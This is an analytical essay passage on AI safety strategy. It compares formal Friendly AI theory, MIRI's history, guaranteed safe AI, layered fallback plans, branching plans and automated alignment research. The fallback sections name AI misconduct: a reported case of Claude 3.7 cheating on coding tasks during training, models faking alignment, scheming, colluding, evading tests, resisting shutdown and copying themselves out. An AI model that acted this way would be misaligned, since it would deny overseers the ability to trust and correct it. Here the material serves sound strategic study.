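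A proof that covers every change replaces a billion separate risks with one shared risk, that the proof or its assumptions are wrong. If that risk is 10 percent, the goals have a 90 percent chance of surviving whether there are a thousand changes or a billion. Yudkowsky thought such a proof might be possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, so people can reason about code more exactly than about the outside world.

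The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that e never falls, and e would fall if the AI became better at checking its own changes. If e starts at one in 1,000 and drops by 1 percent with each change, the expected number of corruptions never exceeds 0.1, and the goals have a 90 percent chance of surviving forever. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a reason to expect some such improvement. Most AIs should refuse changes that they can foresee would alter their goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. This helps only if the AI starts with good goals and can correctly predict the effect of a change.

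The number of changes also matters. AI companies now improve their systems mostly by training a new model and testing it before release. Twenty generations with a 1 percent risk each would leave an 82 percent chance of survival, which is a terrible gamble with everyone's lives but far from zero. If AI systems took over the research and changed themselves faster than people could test the results, the number of changes could rise toward Yudkowsky's billion. The argument is therefore much more convincing for a hard takeoff than for a soft one.

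### The argument with Shane Legg

Legg objected to the plan in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. He also thought anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he would rather it "only probably" killed everyone than almost certainly did. He therefore wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

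Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that there is no point in arriving sooner if the outcome isn't good. He thought safety was a very small target and that a near miss would be as bad as any other. But he still counted a plan as a friendly design if someone really knew it had a 1 percent chance of success, and he would have used it if disaster was otherwise 99.9 percent likely.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. If a careful group finishes the theory, it has a 5 percent chance of being the first to build advanced AI, and its AI would be 90 percent likely to be safe. If it hurries, its chance of being first rises to 40 percent. Anyone else's AI is 1 percent likely to be safe. Finishing the theory then gives about a 5.5 percent chance of a safe outcome, and hurrying does better only if the rushed design is more than about 12 percent likely to be safe.

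Nesov's reply therefore works if partial safety research adds almost nothing, but not if it adds a moderate amount. A commenter, Yvain2, asked for the minimum amount of friendliness research after which going full speed ahead has the better expected result. Carl Shulman, who worked on strategy at the institute, accepted that a more reckless rival can be a valid reason to cut back on precautions, but warned that people tend to apply this reasoning in a biased way.

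Yudkowsky replied to Legg that friendliness problems are AI problems with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. He thought doing the right thing could not be a separate module, because it is what the whole AI does. If so, a group that solved friendliness would also have solved much of AI. Legg still thought a small group was even less likely to finish first, because it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

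Events have supported Legg's view of the race, since AI companies built today's models without the theory Yudkowsky wanted. Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that people probably don't need coherent concepts of optimization to reach strong AI, since evolution produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing. Yudkowsky could still be right that an AI needs the theory to be safe. That would be the worst case for his plan, because competitors could ignore the theory without slowing down.

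The group with the theory might not have to build the AI itself. Nesov suggested convincing the leading project to let a friendliness team work on its design, and *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* mentions giving the theory to other builders. But Yudkowsky never had much hope of handing results to a project that was about to finish, because the project would need to have taken safety seriously from the ground up. The earlier deadline would therefore still apply, and the builders would have to want the theory before they knew it was necessary.

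### What MIRI tried

In 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI (2013) divided the open questions into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state clearly, and math problems, which a mathematician could start on at once. Working out what humans would value after further reflection was a philosophy problem. MIRI hoped that all such problems would eventually become math problems, as questions about information did when Claude Shannon defined information in 1948. It started with the math problems partly because outsiders would engage with them. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft within hours. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the change led the institute to produce about as much public friendliness research in one year as it had in all earlier years combined.

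One of the math problems was the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem prevents an AI that accepts only changes it can prove safe from trusting a successor that reasons in the same formal system. By the theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The AI can prove the reliability of successors that use a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

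The institute made progress on problems like this one. Four people at a workshop in November 2012 produced a probabilistic logic that gets around a related limit, Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define its own truth. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, Soares scored progress on each topic from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable).

| Topic | What it concerns | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
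|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Judging unproved mathematical claims, and learning about a world one is part of | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | What makes a choice rational | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Trusting a successor smarter than oneself | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | Staying safe when the designers have made mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | Giving an AI the right goals | 1 | 2 | 1 |

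The high scores are for theories of how an ideal AI would reason. The two topics closest to what most people would call safety have the lowest scores, and Soares had forecast a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016. MIRI's decision theorists had also begun to use probability instead of provability, because most of the progress on trusting a successor had come from probabilistic methods.

By then MIRI's senior staff thought strong AI might come sooner than they had expected, and they started a second line of research. They wanted to replace gradient descent, which trains nearly all current AI by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The new method would apply to a similarly broad range of problems, but people could understand and align it from the start, even if it was much less efficient. MIRI kept the details secret, partly to avoid helping others build strong AI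 faster. Publishing solutions to friendliness problems would help them do so if those problems really are AI problems.

Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Infinity confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but does not confuse a good student today, because later mathematicians found better concepts. Soares thought alignment still lacked such concepts, and admitted that MIRI was confused about how to state the problem precisely. But he was hopeful, because ordinary good engineers could now speed up research that had previously depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, and none of his colleagues expected the work to die out soon.

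Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that this research had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. They stopped partly because it was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. MIRI's spending had grown from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, so lack of money was not the obvious cause, though some of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

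After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI turned to policy. In its 2024 strategy, it wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 had impressed some of its researchers more than they expected, and in a late 2023 poll their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI had predicted, so it decided to press for an international halt. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed because she thought research was still what MIRI did best. MIRI (2024) announced that the team working on the older mathematical program would leave at the end of June to continue independently.

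Yudkowsky and Soares already held a more extreme view, which the same strategy mentions in a footnote. They thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting the technical problem.

This history is better evidence about how long a theory would take than about whether one is possible. The people with the most faith in the approach concluded that it would be late, but that doesn't prove a theory is impossible. MIRI may have carried out a good idea badly, and until 2017 it had planned to level off at 13 to 17 researchers, which is a small team for founding a science.

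### Guarantees with a number attached

Others hope for proofs in a new form. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGI and argues that researchers have given up too easily on understanding what happens inside AI systems. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, proposed combining proofs with scientific models of the world.

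People usually call this approach guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, and a specification of which outcomes in that model are unacceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI's actions keep the probability of an unacceptable outcome below a stated limit. MIRI wanted a theory of how an ideal mind reasons, but guaranteed safe AI doesn't need one. Even an AI that nobody understands could propose a plan, as long as the plan comes with a proof the verifier can check.

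Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of catastrophe, and let δ be the chance that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

P(catastrophe) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 5 percent, the overall limit is about 5 percent, and a proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

Cryptographers have known about this gap for decades. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number, and MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) uses this as its opening example of "provable security". The proof is correct, but it covers an attacker who sees only the public key and the encrypted messages. It does not model an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt a few chosen messages, and that attacker can use the answers to factor the number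 and read everything.

Guaranteed safe AI is still mostly a research program. Dalrymple wrote in 2023 that there was no known technical solution for making powerful AI interact with the world as intended. Nobody has yet published such a guarantee for a leading general-purpose model. In August 2026, ARIA made the research area part of a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

### What cheap proofs leave unsolved

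Proving theorems has meanwhile become far easier. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs also have Lean versions.

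This removes two old objections to formal safety: that people needed years to write long formal proofs, and that they made mistakes. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* points out that published proofs are often wrong, which limits how much confidence they deserve, and Fox and Sotala had the same worry about a proof of friendliness. A computer that checks every step removes most of that risk. It also no longer matters much who or what wrote the proof, and Yudkowsky was willing to give the proof-finding part of a Friendly AI that freedom.

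But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. Someone has to check that the theorem expresses what they meant. Mathematicians had stated both of these problems exactly decades before AI solved them. In MIRI's 2013 terms, AI has become extremely good at math problems, but someone still has to turn the philosophy problems into math. Even if proofs had been easy to produce, MIRI's later research might still have failed, because it lacked the right concepts more than it lacked proofs.

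In ordinary software, a good specification is a mathematical rule relating a program's inputs to its outputs. Engineers already write machine-checked proofs that programs follow such rules, which works because the rules are short. The rule for sorting a list, for example, takes a line or two. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) recommends proving this about the code that actually runs, ideally including the operating system and hardware. That would address Fox and Sotala's other concern, that programmers might make mistakes when they turn a correct theory into a program.

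There is no such rule for "safe". Suppose the specification forbids any action that causes a death. Almost every decision about medicine, roads or energy changes who dies and when, so an AI that obeyed it literally could do nothing useful. An exception for deaths that would have happened anyway would require defining which deaths those are. A looser rule might list particular disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it would permit any disaster that nobody had thought to list.

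Modeling the world is hard for a different reason. An AI that runs a power grid acts on equipment that engineers can measure and describe with equations, so a guarantee about voltage is realistic. But an AI that advises millions of people acts through their decisions, so a proof about its effects would need a model of how they will respond, including to ideas that nobody has heard before.

The advocates have replies to both problems. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* states the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of the physical and social conditions of human flourishing, and it recommends starting now. *Provably safe systems* suggests that researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks might also extract what a network has learned and put it into a formal language, in which they could prove things about it.

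It also argues for securing the physical and digital infrastructure that AI acts through, because an AI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. This approach makes the specifications much easier to write. A manufacturer could try to prove that a DNA synthesizer will make only sequences on an approved list, without defining human flourishing or understanding the AI that sends the orders.

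Such proofs are worth having, and AI should make them much easier to produce. But each proof covers a single device, and an AI trying to cause harm would look for a device that has no proof. A comprehensive world model might cover the remaining devices, but its advocates say only that it will "eventually" be possible, and Kokotajlo's median date for strong AI is now less than two years away.

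## The case for a fallback plan

If strong AI arrives within a few years, its builders will have to use whatever safety measures exist by then, which will not include a complete theory. Fox and Sotala had a situation like this in mind in 2013 when they asked the Singularity Institute for imperfect safeguards.

### The 2013 argument

Fox and Sotala described the institute's plan as two steps: work out a perfect theory, then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else builds an unsafe one. The institute was ahead on the theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but Fox and Sotala saw no reason why it should also be ahead in building the AI. The AGI projects of the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems whose parts might combine in ways nobody had planned. A team that will use anything that seems to work has more options than one that must prove things about its design,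 so it will probably finish first.

People at the institute had told Fox and Sotala that whoever solved the friendliness problems would gain a head start, since these are also AI problems, as Yudkowsky had told Legg. Fox and Sotala doubted this, even if the theory described an ideal intelligence. They compared it to AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly rational agent, from which researchers had built only toy systems. Any AI that runs on real hardware needs shortcuts that the ideal version doesn't have.

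A proof about the ideal design would therefore not fully cover the program people actually ran, and the proof might contain a mistake anyway. Fox and Sotala concluded that even a Friendly AI built from the theory would need the same imperfect protections as a messy one. This is a strong argument for working on those protections, because the work is useful whether or not the theory succeeds.

Their last premise was that takeoff might be soft. In that case, imperfect measures might keep roughly human-level systems from doing serious harm while other people finished the theory, perhaps with those systems' help. They accepted that if the first AGI made itself superintelligent almost at once, only the theory could help, and it would be worth pursuing even if it was very unlikely to succeed, but nobody knew that this would happen.

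One of the institute's staff conceded much of this in the comments. He said that the institute's design probably would not have a lead over others, that complete proofs of friendliness were impossible and that an AI would need several layers of safety. The remaining dispute was whether imperfect measures could work well enough to be worth anyone's time.

### What the numbers imply

Fox and Sotala compared a 10 percent chance of achieving full safety with a 40 percent chance of achieving measures that are 40 percent likely to work. The theory is then worth 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and the fallback is worth 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. If q is the true chance that the measures work once they are in place, the fallback is better when:

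0.40 × q > 0.10, or q > 0.25

Yudkowsky replied that q, the chance that such measures work, is really about zero. If q is zero, the fallback is worth nothing, however likely people are to have it ready.

Fox and Sotala thought that people who say they are 99 percent sure on the basis of intuition should be about 70 percent sure. If we lower Yudkowsky's confidence that heuristic measures would fail to 70 percent, q is 30 percent and the fallback is better, by 0.12 to 0.10. But Fox and Sotala's own 40 percent was just as much of a guess, and it also depends on the takeoff. If the measures work 40 percent of the time in a soft takeoff and never in a hard one, the fallback is better only if a soft takeoff is more than 62.5 percent likely.

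But people can pursue both strategies at once, which Fox and Sotala recommended. If the two succeed or fail independently, and t is the chance that the theory succeeds, the combined chance of a safe outcome is:

t + (1 − t) × 0.40 × q

| True chance that the measures work | Fallback alone | Theory and fallback together | How far the theory's 10% chance could fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 | to 0% |
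| 25% | 0.10 | 0.19 | to 0% |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.14 | to 6.3% |
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.104 | to 9.6% |

The last column accounts for people moving from the theory to the fallback, and gives the point at which doing both is no better than working on the theory alone. If the fallback measures have a 10 percent chance of working, they are a poor replacement for the theory, but they are worth having even if they reduce the theory's chance of success by more than a third.

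Someone can mostly agree with Yudkowsky and still reach that 10 percent. A 75 percent chance that he is right that q is zero and a 25 percent chance that Fox and Sotala's 40 percent is right average out to 10 percent. The fallback is a waste only for someone who is nearly certain that it can't work. Muehlhauser told Open Philanthropy that his expectations about AI were more spread out than Yudkowsky's, which makes a fallback worth more to someone like him.

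### Correcting a design or abandoning it

Yudkowsky saw a smaller role for such measures, as "fallback strategies rather than core strategies". They might reveal an unsafe design early enough for its builders to abandon it. He thought it was suicidal to correct the problem and announce that the AI was back on track. He also warned that such a check would not survive in an AI that rewrites itself unless the AI preferred being stopped and examined to carrying on, and nobody knew how to give an AI that preference.

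Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes something close to what he warned against. The name refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers test a model for signs of misalignment at several points in training. If they find any, they look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage and retrain it. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned, then keep looking for problems after release. For example, when Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, it partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

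Anthropic argues that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, but that detecting a badly misaligned model looks feasible. It admits that this approach largely means giving up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety, and that repeated testing weakens the tests, because the model that finally passes may be good at evading them.

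An example with invented numbers shows how serious this can be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case one training attempt in ten produces a dangerous model, or hard, in which case every attempt does. The tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. A model that passes at the first attempt has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. If the developers had to retrain once before a model passed, the chance is 53 percent, and if they had to retrain twice, it is 92 percent. Each failure is evidence that alignment is hard, and if it is hard, any model that passes is a dangerous one that the tests missed.

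The example assumes that retraining never fixes the cause of the problem. Anthropic expects that it often will, and thinks developers with excellent versions of all the tests it lists might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three tests, a handful of repeats could be too many. If attempts keep failing in consistent ways, Anthropic would change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable, which is much like the use Yudkowsky had in mind. But Anthropic doesn't say how many failures that would take, and a company with competitors will always have a reason to try again.

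Anthropic designed the plan for AI at about the level of a human expert and expects it to start failing for systems that reason far better than people. Anthropic hopes that AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

### Layers that fail together

Most fallback plans combine several imperfect measures, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two measures each miss half of all failures independently, a quarter of failures get past both, but if they always miss the same failures, half get past both and the second measure adds nothing.

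In 2013, a commenter on Fox and Sotala's essay proposed many levels of security, so that an error in one would not ruin the whole system. Another replied that an AI smarter than its designers would almost certainly find a single flaw that defeated every level at once. The first commenter thought this credited the AI with magical powers. A third thought both were missing Yudkowsky's point that layers of security around an AI with badly designed goals might add some safety, but never enough to justify building it.

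How much the layers help probably depends on why they fail. Accidental failures have no particular reason to coincide, but an AI looking for a way past the layers will search for places where they all fail, and a more capable AI will search better. Layers may also do little about a mistake that nobody recognizes. A commenter asked how they would help if a subtle error in an AI's goals left humanity with a tenth of the good it might have had. The reply was that certain wrong actions could set off an alarm, and that an AI designed to leave Earth alone would limit the damage. But an alarm helps only if someone has thought of the actions that should set it off.

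*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example of how much independence matters. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures are perfectly correlated.

Even a little correlation between the techniques' failures removes most of the benefit of combining them. If something defeats all ten techniques in just 1 percent of cases, the total risk is about 1 percent, which is a hundred million times as high as with full independence. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely change that. A less reliable technique can be a better addition if it fails independently. Suppose the existing layers fail 10 percent of the time. A new one that fails half the time, but independently, lowers the risk to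 5 percent. A more reliable one that fails in exactly the same cases as the others leaves it at 10 percent.

To see which techniques share weaknesses, Dung and Mai checked seven of them against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for the technique.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
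- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behavior learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer | 5 | 0 |
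| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
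| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, then trains them on the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques in the table are cheap and work with the way companies already train models, but all three could fail under the same five conditions, so a company that uses them together has fewer independent layers of protection than it appears to. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses, but they would probably be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that a company in a race would not use them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

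They think combining debate with representation engineering is more promising for companies. Only one of the seven conditions, the failure of good behavior to carry over to new situations, could clearly cause both to fail. But as of October 2025 they knew of no leading model that used debate. Their table also records judgments, not measured failure rates, and two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together.

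Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, developers might prepare a way of training AI to be less likely to resist shutdown, and switch to it if resistance became a serious problem. Someone would have to develop that method before the problem appeared.

### What a fallback costs

Fox and Sotala raised one objection to their own proposal. The institute was the only group working on a formal theory, so perhaps it should stick to that and leave the safeguards to the people building messy AGIs, who knew those systems better. A commenter agreed, saying that many of the safeguards were ordinary computer security that universities and companies were already handling. Someone suggested in reply publishing articles on how to apply that knowledge to AGI, saying that this would be far easier than developing the theory and that no one else was doing it.

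Work on a fallback may not take much away from theoretical research, because the two call for different skills. A good security engineer might not have been able to solve the problem of an AI trusting its successor. Money and management time are easier to move between the two, so they compete more within a small organization than across the whole field.

Another commenter pointed out that safeguards are useless if the people who build the first AGI don't care enough to use them. Yudkowsky's theory has the same problem, and probably a worse one, because it would have required developers to start again, whereas they can add a ready-made safeguard to a nearly finished project.

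A fallback could also make people less careful. Suppose a developer without a fallback is 30 percent likely to launch a dangerous AI, and a launch is 90 percent likely to end in catastrophe, for an overall risk of 27 percent. If a fallback cuts the danger of a launch to 60 percent, it still raises the overall risk if it makes the developer more than 45 percent likely to launch.

How much this matters depends on Fox and Sotala's first premise. If someone is going to launch in any case, the safeguards can't make them less cautious about launching, and they cut the risk from 90 percent to 60. The danger is greatest with a developer who would have waited without the safeguards.

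### A plan for 2027

Google DeepMind now uses reasoning much like Fox and Sotala's. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" measures, which developers can quickly add to existing systems when needed. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the first powerful AI should be as safe as possible even without a finished theory.

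Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goals. In case that fails, they also restrict and monitor the model so that it can't do severe harm. This approach relies on AI improving without large jumps, so that each generation of systems gives some warning about the next. The approach leaves for later both the new risks that superintelligence would bring and goal drift, in which an AI's goals change over time. Yudkowsky's argument about a billion changes concerns goal drift, so the plan covers the period before that argument applies and does not answer it.

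In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company. He asked what plan he would give a company that fully believed this and would carry out any plan that did not delay it by more than three months.

He thought that by the time such an AI existed, the company had to be able to stop anyone from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere, because otherwise nobody could be sure that the other precautions were still in use. He also thought that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly working toward goals its developers did not intend. If both conditions held, the company could use that AI to help make the next one safe.

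He assumed no scientific breakthroughs, no major new laws or treaties and no change in the basic way companies build AI. He therefore gave top priority to security, better tests, understanding when and why models scheme, and ways to restrict and monitor models that nobody yet trusts. Better training methods, a stronger safety culture and more openness about companies' plans came next. He wanted fundamental research to continue, but thought relying on it was too risky with two or three years left.

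Working backward also shows which work has to start early. Hobbhahn noted that some security measures take years to develop but don't seem necessary until a company automates its research. They will be ready only if someone starts on them well before they seem urgent. The same is true of any part of a fallback that takes longer to build than the warning period is likely to last.

Hobbhahn acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. He compared it to making sure a car has brakes without considering seatbelts or airbags. It layers measures without evidence that they fail independently. It may also be inconsistent, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay for some of the measures. When a reader objected that leaving out one of the essential measures would not make catastrophe very likely, Hobbhahn agreed and said he meant that the risk would be higher than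 humanity should accept.

Other readers thought he had left out too much. The plan assumes that governments will not act in time, so it contains nothing to make them more likely to act, or to act well. It barely covers how to give an AI good goals. A company that caught its best model scheming might keep using it because of competition. The plan also stops at the first trustworthy AI, although other groups might soon steal or copy it.

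Hobbhahn's date is now only a year away and falls in the same year as Kokotajlo's latest median for the automated coder. Hobbhahn hoped that companies would turn their safety policies into more detailed plans. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), Anthropic has instead made its policy much less strict than the one it first outlined, and many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model from use.

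### Plans with branches

A fallback plan can itself be a long chain of steps, and it fails if any one of them does. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls a plan like this depth-first. He takes Google DeepMind's approach as his example because he considers it the best that any leading company had published by April 2025, and he lists eight conditions that it needs:

1. AI improves fairly predictably.
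2. There is enough time to respond when new abilities appear.
3. Someone can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities when a model has them.
5. Developers can align the AI that helps with alignment research, or easily see that it is misaligned, or manage without aligning it.
6. The company spends enough computing power on safety when it could use it for something more profitable.
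7. An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself a threat to humanity's survival.
8. An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment.

If each condition is 90 percent likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. For the whole plan to be 90 percent likely to succeed, each condition would have to be about 98.7 percent likely to hold. If the conditions are each 90 percent likely but not independent, the plan's chance of success could range from 20 percent, if no two ever failed together, to 90 percent, if all eight always held or failed together.

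Dickens may be a little too pessimistic about this plan. The last four conditions are about using AI to solve alignment, and Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not primarily aimed at that, though developers could adapt it. The other four conditions alone give a 66 percent chance of success, which is still poor when failure could mean extinction.

His remedy is to add alternatives, so that one action works if condition A holds, another works even if A is false, and a third works if the first two fail. In the example, a second complete plan with the same 43 percent chance would raise the overall chance to 68 percent if the two plans were independent. Giving each of the eight steps its own independent backup, also 90 percent likely to work, would instead raise it to 92 percent.

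Backups for single steps are therefore worth more when they exist, but some steps have no backup within the plan. If AI improves too fast for anyone to respond, better tests will not help. Only a different kind of plan will, such as one that slows AI down. This is why Dickens thinks the broadest branches matter most and would not try to map every sub-branch.

Even people who reject a company's main plan may want that plan to have branches. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use AI to align AI but praised the company for publishing it. Their colleague Rob relayed their challenge for Anthropic and DeepMind each to publish a plan too, "possibly a branching one" if they faced crucial uncertainties. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes more than one acceptable outcome for an imaginary developer, Magma. Magma can automate safety work well enough that its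 human researchers can retire, or it can join other developers in a long pause.

Other branching plans depend on how much help safety researchers can expect. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans, each needing less political support than the one before. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D only a small team inside the company is trying to reduce the risk.

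*The current bottleneck is political will* reports Greenblatt's tentative estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A. If those are right, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the total risk by 3.8 points. In a world certain to follow Plan D, better safety measures could achieve about the same reduction by lowering the risk from 45 percent to 41. Someone who expects Plan D can therefore still do worthwhile work, either by improving it or by trying to make a better plan possible.

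Dickens considers the broadest published plan to be that of Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and at some point they use them.
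- **US National Project:** The US government races to build superintelligence and to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** Private companies keep developing AI with little government involvement, much as they do today.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** AI advances slowly because countries threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead.

They rate each scenario on four dangers. Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

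| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they describe each scenario as if the world were already in it. A halt looks best partly because its ratings don't account for how hard it would be to achieve, although Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. Fox and Sotala's arithmetic applies here too, because a very safe outcome that people are unlikely to reach can be worth less than a moderately safe one that they can probably reach.

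Barnett and Scher allow for this by asking how the world could move from one scenario to another. For example, a national project might discover that its strategy was too dangerous and look for a way out, or two countries that had been threatening each other with sabotage might agree to inspections. They admit that too few people currently support a halt, so they mainly ask that humanity preserve the option. Some of the preparation, such as keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and measuring what other countries' systems can do, would help both a national project and a halt.

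Other preparations help in one scenario and do harm in another. Hobbhahn's plan requires security strong enough that nobody can steal a company's best model. But the threat of sabotage keeps AI development slow only if security is good enough to keep out terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. A company that fully protected its models would therefore undermine the fallback plan that relies on this threat.

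## The case for having AI systems do the safety research

Hobbhahn's plan stops at the first AI that a company can trust to help with safety research. Supporters of automated alignment research expect this AI and its successors to do most of the remaining work. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so they probably can't finish the work alone if strong AI is two or three years away.

The proposal is to have each generation of AI work on making the next one safe. Developers first build an AI that can do alignment research about as well as the best human researchers but can't yet cause a catastrophe. They check that it isn't secretly working against them, then have many copies of it work on making a somewhat more capable successor safe. The successor does the same for the system after it. People have to align only the first of these systems themselves, which should be far easier than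 aligning a superintelligence.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the first AI system able to do this research well an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product a startup sells before building the full version. The plan works only if AI becomes a good alignment researcher before it becomes dangerous. That is plausible, because an AI can run useful experiments without being able to defeat everyone who might stop it. But an AI that understands safeguards well enough to improve them also knows a lot about getting around them, so AI could become dangerous soon after it becomes useful.

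If the gap exists, safety research could finish sooner, because the amount of research would no longer depend on how many people do it. A company running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working five times as fast as a person, would get 50,000 person-years of work done in a year. The faster speed could also cut the 25 years of serial steps in Soares's toy model to five years, which hiring more people could not do.

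### OpenAI's four-year deadline

OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to use AI to help judge other AI systems' work, search automatically for bad behavior, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

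One of its first experiments, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), studied how people might supervise an AI more capable than they are. The team used a small model, GPT-2, in place of the human supervisors and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on GPT-2's often mistaken answers. With the best method, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was better than GPT-2 but below GPT-4's full ability.

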